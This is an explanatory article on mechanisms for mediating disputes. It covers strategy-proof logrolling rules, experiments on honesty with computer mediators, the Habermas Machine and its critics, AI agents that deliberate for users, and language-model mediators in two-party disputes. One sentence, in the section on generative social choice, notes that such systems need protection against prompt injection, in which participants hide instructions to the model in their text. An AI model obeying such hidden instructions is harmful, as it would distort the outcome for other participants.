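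1. The tenant privately tells the mediator the latest closing time it would accept, and the owner the earliest.
2. If no time satisfies both limits, the parties go to court.
3. If 10 pm satisfies both, the mediator proposes package 3. Otherwise it proposes the package with the acceptable time closest to 10 pm.
4. Either party can still refuse.

Honesty is safe under two conditions. First, a closing time beyond a party's limit must be a *deal-breaker*, meaning that no share of the grant can make up for it. Second, within its limits, each party must be willing to accept a less preferred closing time in exchange for more money, a property the published article calls *quid pro quo*. Constrained shortlisting requires the tenant to prefer package 3 to 2 and 2 to 1, and the owner to prefer 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. They do if each values half an hour at less than €1,000.

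Suppose the tenant accepts only 9 and 9.30 pm, and the owner accepts every time. The result is package 2. The tenant has these ways to lie:

- It can claim to accept only 9 pm. The result is then package 1, which closes the bar half an hour earlier but costs the tenant €1,000, so the tenant is worse off.
- It can claim to accept 10 pm or later. The result is then package 3, which the tenant can't live with, so it has to refuse and go to court.
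- It can claim that no time is acceptable, which also leads to court.

The owner can't gain by lying either. Claiming a limit of 9.30 pm changes nothing, and claiming a later one sends both parties to court. If both always accepted, the owner could turn package 3 into package 4 by claiming a limit of 10.30 pm, but the extra half hour would cost it €1,000.

The 2018 draft also describes a version in which the mediator asks only one party for its limit. The other party then chooses from a shortlist containing the package at that limit, the middle package, and no agreement on the main issue. With five options, this shortlist can be too short. If the tenant accepts every time and the owner accepts only 10.30 pm or later, constrained shortlisting should lead to package 4, but the shortlist offers only packages 3 and 5. The mediator can fix this by also including every package between the middle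 one and the limit.

Kesten and Özyurt (2024) use a similar trade to get around the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. In their article's online appendix, they add a bonus that the buyer and seller share only if they trade. With the numbers scaled up to euros, each party values the item at either €200 or €600, and the bonus is €400.

| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Price | Seller's bonus | Buyer's bonus |
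|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | €600 | €400 | €200 | €200 |
| €200 | €200 | €200 | €400 | €0 |
| €600 | €600 | €600 | €0 | €400 |
| €600 | €200 | No sale | – | – |

If the buyer values the item at €600, a seller who values it at €200 gains €400 by being honest, half from the price and half from the bonus. By claiming to value it at €600, the seller gets a higher price but no bonus, and still gains €400. If the buyer values the item at €200, the same lie loses the sale.

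### All the rules that work

Constrained shortlisting belongs to a family of rules that Kesten and Özyurt call logrolling mechanisms. They prove that no rule outside this family is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof in their setting. *Strategy-Proof Multi-Issue Mediation* also shows that a rule with all three properties exists if and only if the parties' preferences satisfy quid pro quo. In a logrolling mechanism, the mediator fixes a set of packages like those above and ranks them by priority, then proposes the highest-priority package whose closing time both parties accept.

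The proof works because a party's limit doesn't affect how it ranks the packages it accepts. Suppose a tenant would accept either of two packages whether its limit was 10 pm or 10.30 pm, but the rule picks the first package if the tenant states 10 pm and the second if it states 10.30 pm. For honesty to be the best answer, a tenant whose true limit is 10 pm must prefer the first package, and one whose true limit is 10.30 pm must prefer the second. But the two tenants rank these packages identically, so this is impossible. The rule therefore can't choose one package in one case and the other in another when both are available, so it must follow a fixed order of priority.

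A strategy-proof rule can still favour one party through its priority order. If the tenant would trade every half hour for €1,000, its favourite package is number 5, with an 11 pm closing time and €5,000. A mediator could rank package 5 first, then 4, 3, 2 and 1. If both parties accept every closing time, the tenant then gets its favourite package. The owner has no reason to lie and prefers this result to court, but the rule still favours the tenant. The reverse order favours an owner who is equally willing to trade.

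Kesten and Özyurt choose among these rules by squaring each party's rank for the closing time and for the share of the grant, then adding the four squares. Package 3 is each party's third choice on both issues, so it scores 4 × 3² = 36. Packages 2 and 4 score 40, and packages 1 and 5 score 52. Constrained shortlisting has the lowest total score over all possible pairs of limits. But as with fallback bargaining, its outcome depends on who writes the list. If the owner replaces 9 pm with 11.30 pm, the middle option moves from 10 to 10.30 pm.

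### How realistic the conditions are

The guarantee fails if a party cares too much about the main issue. If half an hour is worth €1,500 to the tenant, it gains by claiming to accept only 9 pm, because moving from package 2 to package 1 costs it only €1,000. The mediator can guarantee that honest answers are best only if it has information showing that the second issue is valuable enough, but it never asks the parties how strongly they feel.

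Hakimov and colleagues designed a laboratory test that includes cases where this condition fails. Pairs divide 100 items of type A, for which each person has a private outside option, and 100 items of type B, which both lose if they disagree. An A item is worth one point, and a B item is worth w points, where w varies from person to person between 0.7 and 1.3. If a person who gets *a* items of type A receives 100 − *a* of type B, the total value is

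a + w(100 − a) = 100w + (1 − w)a

When w is below 1, every extra A item raises this total, so the person has a reason to exaggerate their outside option. With w = 0.8, an even split is worth 90 points and a 70–30 split is worth 94. With w = 1.2, the same change lowers the value from 110 points to 106. All values of w are equally likely, so about half of the participants fail the condition. The researchers finished collecting data in July 2023, but their registry entry, last updated in April 2026, contains no results.

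Some evidence suggests that people will trade across issues. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) found that laboratory bargainers often agreed on the efficient set of issues despite knowing little about each one. Good agreements depended on bargainers being able to bundle issues. Extra information led to more agreements when there was little to gain, but it could also encourage risk-taking and conflict.

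The assumption that people have deal-breakers is harder to defend, because many tenants who say they could never accept 10.30 pm would accept it for enough money. Kesten and Özyurt suggest family disputes, in which custody is the main issue and money the second, and employment disputes, in which a former employee also wants a good reference. But they assume that everyone knows both sides prefer any division of the money to going to court, and someone with a strong legal case may not. If both issues have private outside options, the impossibility result applies again.

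Their definition of efficiency is also weaker than it sounds, because it excludes only results that the mediator could improve on for every preference it considers possible. Suppose half an hour is worth €300 to the tenant and €800 to the owner, and both accept any closing time. Constrained shortlisting gives them package 3. Closing at 11 pm, with €4,000 for the tenant and €2,000 for the owner, would be worth €400 more to the tenant and €600 more to the owner. The mediator can't find this deal because it has no figures for what half an hour is worth to either party.

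### Do people tell mediators the truth?

Even without a strategy-proof rule, parties may be more honest with a mediator than with each other. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this with 144 people, mostly students, who were paired to divide 100 points. Each person was either strong or weak and knew only their own strength. If a pair failed to agree, they lost 30 points. A strong player then got all of the remaining 70 against a weak one, while two players of equal strength got 35 each.

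In one version, the players sent each other messages about their strength before making demands. In another, they sent these messages privately to a computer mediator, which proposed a split that either could reject. The players knew the computer's program, which sometimes refused to mediate if someone claimed to be strong. This made bluffing risky for a weak player. In theory, everyone could be honest and accept every proposal.

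| | Direct messages | Computer mediator | Best case in theory with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it (half of players strong) | 31% | 57% | 100% |
| Weak players who admitted it (a third strong) | 30% | 64% | 100% |
| Pairs that agreed (half strong) | 57% | 55% | 88% |
| Pairs that agreed (a third strong) | 49% | 46% | 78% |

The mediator made weak players much more honest, but it didn't lead to more agreements. One reason is that weak players still bluffed often enough for the computer to refuse many cases. In the sessions where half of the players were strong, strong players who had reported their strength honestly also rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals they received.

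In those sessions, the computer deliberately hid the opponent's strength. It proposed 50–50 half of the time when both players claimed to be strong, and three-eighths of the time when only one did. If everyone is honest, a strong player who receives this proposal has a 4/7 chance of facing another strong player and a 3/7 chance of facing a weak one. Fighting is then worth

4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50

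points, exactly the same as accepting. If half of the weak players bluff, fighting is worth about 51 points, so a strong player should reject. This small change in what is best for one player can destroy many agreements. A strategy-proof rule avoids this weakness because a party doesn't have to rely on the other's honesty.

When other participants acted as mediators, fewer pairs agreed (50% and 40%), but weak players were more honest with these human mediators than in direct messages. The *Mediated Talk Encyclopedia Entry* describes an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim (2023) that also found that people revealed more through a mediator than in direct talk.

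Another approach is to expect exaggeration and correct for it. In an online experiment in June 2026, Hakimov had an algorithm predict people's outside options from their requests whenever the requests added up to more than 100, then propose a split based on those predictions. An update in July reported that requests didn't differ significantly from those under the ordinary rule, so people didn't seem to inflate them to offset the correction. But each person played only four rounds, and parties who use such a system regularly could learn to ask for more.

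### Meeting the parties step by step

Sometimes the parties don't yet know what an agreement is worth to them. A retired judge who mediates a lawsuit, for example, may understand the likely outcome in court better than either side. In *Shuttle diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) show that such a mediator can reach an efficient outcome by going back and forth between the parties and letting each learn its own value gradually.

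Suppose a seller may transfer an asset to a buyer. Each party's value for it is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €100, and neither party knows its own value yet. The mediator announces a price of €50. It then meets repeatedly with each party in private, and at each meeting the party checks whether its value is the highest or lowest still possible. When the remaining range is €10 to €90, for instance, the buyer learns whether its value is exactly €10, exactly €90 or in between. A party that learns its value stops the process and decides whether to trade at €50.

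This decision is always efficient. If the buyer learns that the asset is worth €90 to them, the seller's value can't be higher, so the buyer should get the asset. If the buyer learns that it is worth €10 to them, the seller's value can't be lower, so the seller should keep it. The parties never state a number, and the mediator doesn't learn their values.

A party also has no reason to stop early. At the start, the buyer expects the asset to be worth €50, so buying it immediately at €50 brings no expected gain. If the buyer waits and both parties follow the procedure, there is a 50% chance that the buyer values the asset more than the seller does. The buyer's value then averages about €67, so the expected gain from waiting is about €8. The seller's expected gain from waiting is the same. Any price from a third to two-thirds of the maximum value keeps both parties willing to wait, and €50 also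 splits the expected gains equally.

Gottardi and Mezzetti prove that no single-round procedure can guarantee efficiency, even if the mediator chooses what each party learns. Learning slowly helps because it leaves a party with fewer useful lies at each step. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out efficiency here because it assumes that the parties know their values from the beginning. The procedure still works if the parties start with some private knowledge, but it fails if they already know too much, as may happen when a party's own lawyer has already assessed the case.

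The procedure may also require a stronger commitment than ordinary mediation. When one party stops and decides, the other has to comply, even though it still doesn't know exactly what the asset is worth to it. If both parties' values come from the same distribution, the mediator can set a price at which the other party doesn't expect to lose from the trade. If the distributions differ, there may be no such price, and the other party might refuse the trade if it were free to. Gottardi and Mezzetti offer a variant for such cases, in which the parties trade the asset back and forth as they learn what it is worth to them. Neither expects to lose from any of these trades, and the result is approximately efficient.

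## Writing a group statement that people with opposed views will endorse

The methods described so far choose from a list of deals or move terms along a scale. Sometimes the outcome is a text, such as a town's position on a new road, and there are too many possible wordings to list. A language model can draft wordings from what people write about the issue. It can also predict how each person would rank the drafts, so the mediator doesn't have to ask people thousands of comparison questions. But the predictions may be wrong, and people can't defend a draft that the mediator discards before they see it.

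The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They collected the data in 2023 with language models that are weak by today's standards.

### From private opinions to a group statement

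Groups of about five people consider a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements of the group's view. A second model predicts how each person would rank them. The program combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule, the Schulze method, and keeps the winner. It repeats this step to produce several statements to show the group.
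3. The participants rate and rank these statements. The program applies the Schulze method again, this time to their real rankings.
4. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement. The program uses the critiques to write and select revised statements in the same way as before.
5. The participants rate and rank the revised statements, then choose between the initial winner and the revised winner.

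The program therefore holds two kinds of election, one with predicted votes and one with real votes.

| Input | Type | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and critiques | Participants' own text | Writing statements and predicting rankings |
| Each person's order of the 16 candidates | Predicted ranking | Deciding which statements the group sees |
| Each person's order of the statements shown | Real ranking | Choosing the winner |
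| Agreement with each statement, and its quality | Ratings | Measuring success; quality ratings also helped train the models |
| Initial or revised winner | Comparison | The final choice |
| Position on the question, before and after | Ratings | Measuring division |

The model that makes the predictions gives each statement a score r for each person. Tessler and colleagues trained it on earlier participants' rankings, which they split into pairs. They fitted the scores so that the probability of a person preferring statement s to statement t is

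e^r(s) / (e^r(s) + e^r(t))

A statement that scores one point higher than another therefore has about a 73% chance of being the one the person prefers. The program uses only the order of these scores to pick a winner.

An earlier version, from 2022, combined the scores directly, for example by maximising the group's total. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the strength of preferences may not be comparable between people, and that maximising a total may reward people who exaggerate.

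### How the Schulze method picks a winner

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time and counts how many people prefer each. Suppose five people rank three statements about the voting age. "Lower" would let people vote from 16 in all elections, "Keep" would leave the age at 18, and "Local" would lower it to 16 for local elections only.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
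|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Lower | Local | Keep |
| Two people | Keep | Local | Lower |
| One person | Local | Lower | Keep |

Local beats Lower by three votes to two, and beats Keep by the same margin. It wins, although only one person ranks it first.

Sometimes every statement loses to another. Suppose the two people who want Lower move Local to the bottom of their rankings. Keep now beats Local 4–1, Local beats Lower 3–2, and Lower beats Keep 3–2. To break this cycle, the Schulze method compares chains of victories. The strength of a chain is the smallest number of winning votes in any of its victories.

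| Pair | Strongest chain in one direction | Strongest chain in the other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and Local | Keep beats Local: 4 | Local beats Lower, which beats Keep: 3 | Keep is ahead |
| Lower and Keep | Lower beats Keep: 3 | Keep beats Local, which beats Lower: 3 | Level |
| Local and Lower | Local beats Lower: 3 | Lower beats Keep, which beats Local: 3 | Level |

A statement wins if no other statement is ahead of it. Here Lower and Keep tie, and Local is eliminated, so the program needs a way to break the tie.

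The two people who want Lower might change their rankings on purpose. If a coin toss breaks the tie, they give up a guaranteed second choice for an even chance of their first or last choice. The Schulze method is therefore not strategy-proof, as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies.

Its main advantage here, which fallback bargaining lacks, is that near-copies of a statement don't split the vote. A model that writes 16 statements is likely to produce several that are almost the same. If people could vote only for their favourite, a popular idea might lose because its supporters split between two wordings.

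The Habermas Machine's way of choosing statements works for groups, but it can't choose a compromise between two people, so a mediator between two parties needs another method. If the two disagree about which of two statements is better, the vote is 1–1, so a statement loses only when both of them prefer another. Every Pareto-efficient statement therefore ties for first place. Of the five deals that the tenant and the owner ranked earlier, the Schulze method would eliminate only C, which both like less than B.

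### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the program with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and chose one person in each group at random to be the mediator. They trained these mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each one that the group preferred. The other participants saw one statement from the mediator and one from the program, without a round of critiques, and preferred the program's 56% of the time. The program's statements had about 36% higher odds of receiving a higher agreement rating and about 54% higher odds of receiving a higher quality rating.

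The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training, and the paper describes them as "nonprofessional". They also had to work from written opinions, whereas a professional would normally question the parties and look for concessions. The experiment therefore compares two ways of writing a summary and doesn't show that the program is better than a skilled mediator. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale, since the program needed seconds and the human mediators several minutes.

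The program's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected people's rankings and ratings, but the difference in agreement remained after the researchers controlled for it. A separate panel of 155 people found the program's statements clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion. The panel's judgements did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

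Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, totalling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised winner to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had put more work into it. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements, some of which the program had written without using the critiques. Participants gave higher ranks to the statements written using the critiques.

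### Whether groups became less divided

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. If four people agree with a position and one disagrees, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points. In the same three sets of groups, the score rose by about 9, 9 and 6 points. When one person in a group of five joins the larger side, the score rises by 40 points, so the average rise of 8 points equals roughly one net switch to the larger side for every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

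Another 372 people rated each other's written opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement scores didn't change significantly. But they didn't hold a conversation either, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the program reduces division more than an ordinary discussion would.

Views converged to a similar degree when groups preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that a good statement may matter more than whether a person or the program wrote it. Participants reported no change in their views in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group's view in 30%.

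In all of these experiments, participants didn't have to carry out what the statement proposed, and they had no outside option to give up by agreeing. A tenant might endorse a fair-sounding statement about noise and still refuse to sign a contract that allows music until 11 pm.

### How much weight the minority received

A program that maximises agreement could write what the majority thinks and ignore everyone else. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They used these numbers to place each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

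This measure is approximate, because the correlation between the position of a person's text and their own rating was 0.64. It also can't show whether a statement includes a particular demand that matters to the minority. People's views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In discussions that started with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of cases and the minority in 20% to 26%.

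Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. It met for an hour a week for three weeks, without the expert evidence that such assemblies usually hear. Every group discussed the same nine questions. Agreement within groups rose as before, and opinion across the whole assembly shifted on five questions:

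| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit didn't change. Separate groups might have moved in the same direction because the program's statements leaned that way, but the researchers found no significant link between the statements' leaning and the groups' change in views.

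### When the predictions are wrong

The first election depends entirely on predicted rankings. If the model predicts someone's ranking incorrectly, the election may discard a statement that this person would have ranked first. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who have trouble expressing their views or who don't write in standard English. The Schulze method would then count everyone's ranking equally, even though some of the rankings would be wrong.

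A fair vote also depends on the candidate statements. The 2024 system only stopped the model from repeating a statement exactly, and didn't ensure that the 16 candidates covered the range of opinion. The assessment suggests showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct them, and asking further questions when the model is uncertain about someone.

For larger groups, the assessment proposes working in stages. A thousand people could split into 100 tables of ten. The program would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for the whole group. Participants could inspect the statements at each stage. This is still a proposal, since the experiments used groups of up to five.

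The assessment also doesn't show how people would behave if the outcome mattered. The system treats their opinions and rankings as sincere, but after several rounds, some might learn which ones shift the statement in their favor.

### AI representatives that deliberate for people

Even with predicted rankings, people still have to write opinions, read drafts and return to comment. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents do most of this work. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of the user's views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion for the user, propose group statements and rank all the agents' proposals. The platform picks a winning statement with the Schulze method and updates the choice as new statements or corrections arrive.

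Habermolt therefore needs even less input from people than the Habermas Machine does, and relies even more on prediction. When an agent acts by itself, every vote it casts is a prediction of what its user would want. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

The agents may not capture what is distinctive about their users. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. However, only 33 opinions followed an interview, and the people interviewed may have differed from the others. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions started with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer records of their users' views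 didn't write more distinctive opinions.

Users can correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email invites them to do so. But only eight of the 91 users whose platform-run agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have checked.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten discussions. Two language models, rather than the users themselves, judged how well each statement represented the agents' views and how easily someone could act on it. The platform's own method was the most representative, but it scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. Simply asking a language model to read all the opinions and write something specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether this specific statement was less representative than an ordinary summary. One judged it worse in 74% of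 clear cases, while the other judged it better in 87%.

### Several statements instead of one

When people disagree deeply, a mediator may first need an accurate picture of their positions. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues use a language model to write a short list of statements, each for a different part of the group. They tested the method on the topic of abortion with 100 US residents in August 2024.

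This method required more work from participants than the Habermas Machine did. They answered four open questions, summarised their position, and rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") for how well each captured their view, explaining their ratings. They spent a median of 26 minutes writing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then predicted how each person would rate new statements. On example statements the researchers had withheld from it, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points.

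With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The program looks for a statement that 20 people will all rate as highly as possible, assigns it to the 20 with the highest predicted ratings, and removes them. It then repeats the process with the other 80.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies a condition they call *balanced justified representation*. With n people and k statements, each statement represents n/k people, up to rounding. In any group of at least n/k people who would all rate the same possible statement at θ or more, at least one person is assigned a statement that they rate at θ or more.

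To see why, suppose a group of 20 would all rate some statement 5 or higher, but the program assigns each of them a statement they rate below 5. Just before the program removes the first member of this group, all 20 are still available, so it could choose the statement they like. It therefore chooses that statement or another that at least 20 people rate 5 or higher. Everyone it removes at that step, including the first member of the group, rates the chosen statement 5 or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

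The condition is fairly weak, because it protects only one member of each group. The guarantee also assumes that the program can find the best possible statement and predict every rating exactly. The result doesn't depend on the numerical gaps between ratings, so renumbering the scale from 0 to 100 with the labels in the same order wouldn't change it. But the program compares one person's level of satisfaction with another's, so the method assumes that "excellently" means the same to everyone. The ratings are therefore neither cardinal utilities nor separate rankings.

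If the method has to produce one statement, it picks the one with the highest minimum rating. This resembles fallback bargaining, except that it uses each person's rating of a statement instead of the statement's position in their ranking.

Fish and colleagues tested the list on a new sample of 100 people, assigning 20 to each of the five statements in the way that made the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A list that GPT-4o wrote in a single step did nearly as well, with 78. Three of the method's five statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

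In a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would misrepresent the group. Under their rule, the majority's view gets nine-tenths of the words. Their guarantee weakens gradually as errors in the model's answers grow.

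As a safeguard for important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants also vote on statements that other participants have written. The group would adopt the program's list only if none of those statements revealed a breach of the condition. They also say the system needs protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in their text.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

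Habermas is best known for his theory of how people justify political decisions to each other through argument, and some critics say the machine leaves out this exchange. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the philosophy of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* on BLOG@CACM that people who never interact aren't deliberating. Sætra also points out that the 2024 study didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other. A statement could therefore win support without resolving the underlying conflict.

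In 2026, Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that private mediation may not build trust, but noted that people may speak more freely in private. They also reported that participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is some evidence that participants liked the process, but it doesn't show that they understood each other better.

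An AI system can also prepare people to talk to each other directly. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,173 people in the US, in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some of them talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them. Their groups' discussions then scored higher on a standard measure of quality, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with no preparation and 0.27 compared with reflecting alone. The chatbot's users also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them. These effects are modest, but they are directly relevant to what Sætra says the 2024 study left out.

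A more basic objection is that agreement is the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. On this reading, Habermas thinks people must be open to agreement when they argue, but don't have to reach it. A discussion might usefully end with people discovering that two positions are irreconcilable, yet the machine always produces a statement. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism to the wider use of AI in democratic processes. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces.

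Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not be a shared opinion. A statement can set out what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees, and people can accept it as a basis for further negotiation. This answers part of the objection, but the 2024 system selects statements only by how highly people are likely to rank them, so it will describe a disagreement clearly only if people prefer statements that do so.

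Palomo Hernández also says that the machine applies a utilitarian standard of fairness because it adds up predicted preferences. That is true of the 2022 version, but the 2024 version uses the Schulze method to combine rankings. Another complaint is that an AI model wrote the questions and the designers removed those they thought too provocative. As Palomo Hernández acknowledges, the machine could also be used with questions that participants choose themselves.

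The objection is weaker in a dispute like the one over the bar, because the tenant and the owner want an agreement and either can refuse to sign. A vague text is the greater danger for them. Both might endorse "the bar will close at a reasonable hour", then return to the mediator a month later because one meant 10 pm and the other meant midnight. Selecting wording only for approval does nothing to prevent this. A mediator could require each draft to include a time, a date and the name of the person responsible, even if fewer people like the draft.

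### Tracing a contribution

Participants in the Habermas Machine can read the final statement, but they can't see which opinions shaped each sentence. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) argues that high endorsement isn't enough, and that people should be able to trace and challenge how the program represents them.

Zaghouani proposes splitting each statement into clauses and linking every clause to the contributions that probably influenced it. Similar wording alone is weak evidence, because several people may have made the same point, so the program would also remove a contribution, write the clause again and check whether it changes. In the bar dispute, if a sentence about loudspeakers disappears when the program leaves out the tenant's comments, it probably came from the tenant. Participants could challenge at least three clauses per round, and people whose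 views are less common in the group could challenge more. All participants would also have to approve the final text.

Nobody has yet tested Zaghouani's proposed design. The removal test can miss people's influence when they agree. If ten people ask for quieter music, removing any one request may leave the clause unchanged, even though the requests together caused it. A language model's wording also varies between attempts, so the program would have to write each clause several times to separate a person's influence from chance.

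## Language models mediating disputes between two parties

People in a dispute are often angry, and they may not know what they want until they have argued about it. A language model can read their messages as they argue, suggest terms, and interview each of them in private. Some of these systems also collect numerical utilities from the parties, and others produce them on the parties' behalf, so only part of the evidence concerns mediation without them.

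### An argument about a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, recruited 164 people online to play the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o always played the buyer. The buyer believes the wrong jersey arrived and wants a refund, while the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and whether anyone apologises.

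Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The human mediators were non-professionals from the same recruitment website. The AI mediator consisted of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 mini read each message and rated from 1 to 10 how much the dispute needed an intervention. If the rating was above 7, GPT-5 wrote one. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

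Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues by how much each mattered. The buyer's points were fixed, with 57 on getting a refund. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points. These points are cardinal utilities, so the experiment tests a mediator that sees numerical utilities as well as reading the conversation.

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
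|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without a deal | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Seller's negative emotion, before and after an intervention | 0.24, then 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Opportunities the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in how many disputes ended without a deal were not statistically significant. The clearest effect was on emotion. Anger often fades on its own after it peaks, so a drop after an intervention might have happened anyway. To check, Hale and Gratch used GPT-5 mini to find the points where it would have intervened in the disputes that had no mediator. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly after those points.

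The measure of emotion is rough, however. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored each message, and the researchers added its scores for anger, fear and sadness. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.58 for anger, but at only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. For anger alone, the difference between the three conditions fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

### Whether the deals were better

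A party's score on each issue is the number of points it put on that issue multiplied by how well it did, from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. Its total score is the sum across the four issues. A good trade gives each side what it values most. Suppose a seller puts 60 points on getting the buyer's bad review removed and only 10 on avoiding a refund. If the buyer gets a full refund and removes the review, the buyer gains 57 points and the seller gains 60, for a total of 117. A typical seller put about 30 points on the review and 39 on the refund, so the same trade would produce only 87.

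Hale and Gratch measured this potential for trade by comparing the two lists of points, b for the buyer and s for the seller:

potential = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ × ‖s‖)

The result is 0 if both sides divide their points the same way and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. By this reference's calculation, it is 0.54 for the first seller if the remaining points are split evenly, and 0.08 for a seller with the average division.

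When the potential was high, pairs with the AI mediator tended to score more in total than pairs with a human mediator, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). The effect was significant for the seller's points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). The analysis left out disputes with no mediator, so it doesn't establish that having the AI mediator was better than having none. Walking away counted as zero points for both sides, so the totals reflect both how good the deals were and how often people reached one.

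The AI mediator's suggestions may explain the higher scores. In one message, GPT-5 asked whether the parties would accept a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it, with both sides updating their reviews. A human mediator wrote only that both sides would have to make some compromises. Hale and Gratch say further studies would have to confirm whether such suggestions caused the gains. Suggesting terms also gives a mediator more influence over the outcome than helping people talk does.

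### Preferences that change during the dispute

After the dispute, Hale and Gratch asked people to state their preferences again. The average rank correlation with their first answers was only 0.58, although the points had determined their bonuses. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. With four issues, swapping the first choice with the second and the third with the fourth gives a correlation of 0.6.

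The sellers may have changed their minds while arguing, or may never have been sure. Either way, a mediator that maximised their original points could have pursued an outcome they no longer wanted. Asking for rankings instead wouldn't have solved this, because the order of the issues changed as well as the points. A mediator can reduce the problem by asking late in the process, when people can react to a definite draft.

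### Preparing each party in private

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) presents a system for the private talks that mediators often hold with each party before a joint session. The paper cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, in which 34% skipped this kind of substantive preparation in civil cases and 61% in family cases.

The system consists of four modules, all using GPT-4o. One talks to the user, a second estimates what the user wants and feels, a third checks each reply before the user sees it, and a fourth writes a report for a human mediator. The user describes preferences in ordinary words, and the second module predicts numerical scores from them. The system talks to only one party and has no information about the others, so it can't look for trades between the parties.

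In the first experiment, 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the system for 8 to 10 minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator. The system inferred the students' preferences more accurately, with a root-mean-square error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. Root-mean-square error measures the typical size of an error, giving more weight to large ones. The system's estimates improved during the conversation. On five-point scales, trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point in both groups.

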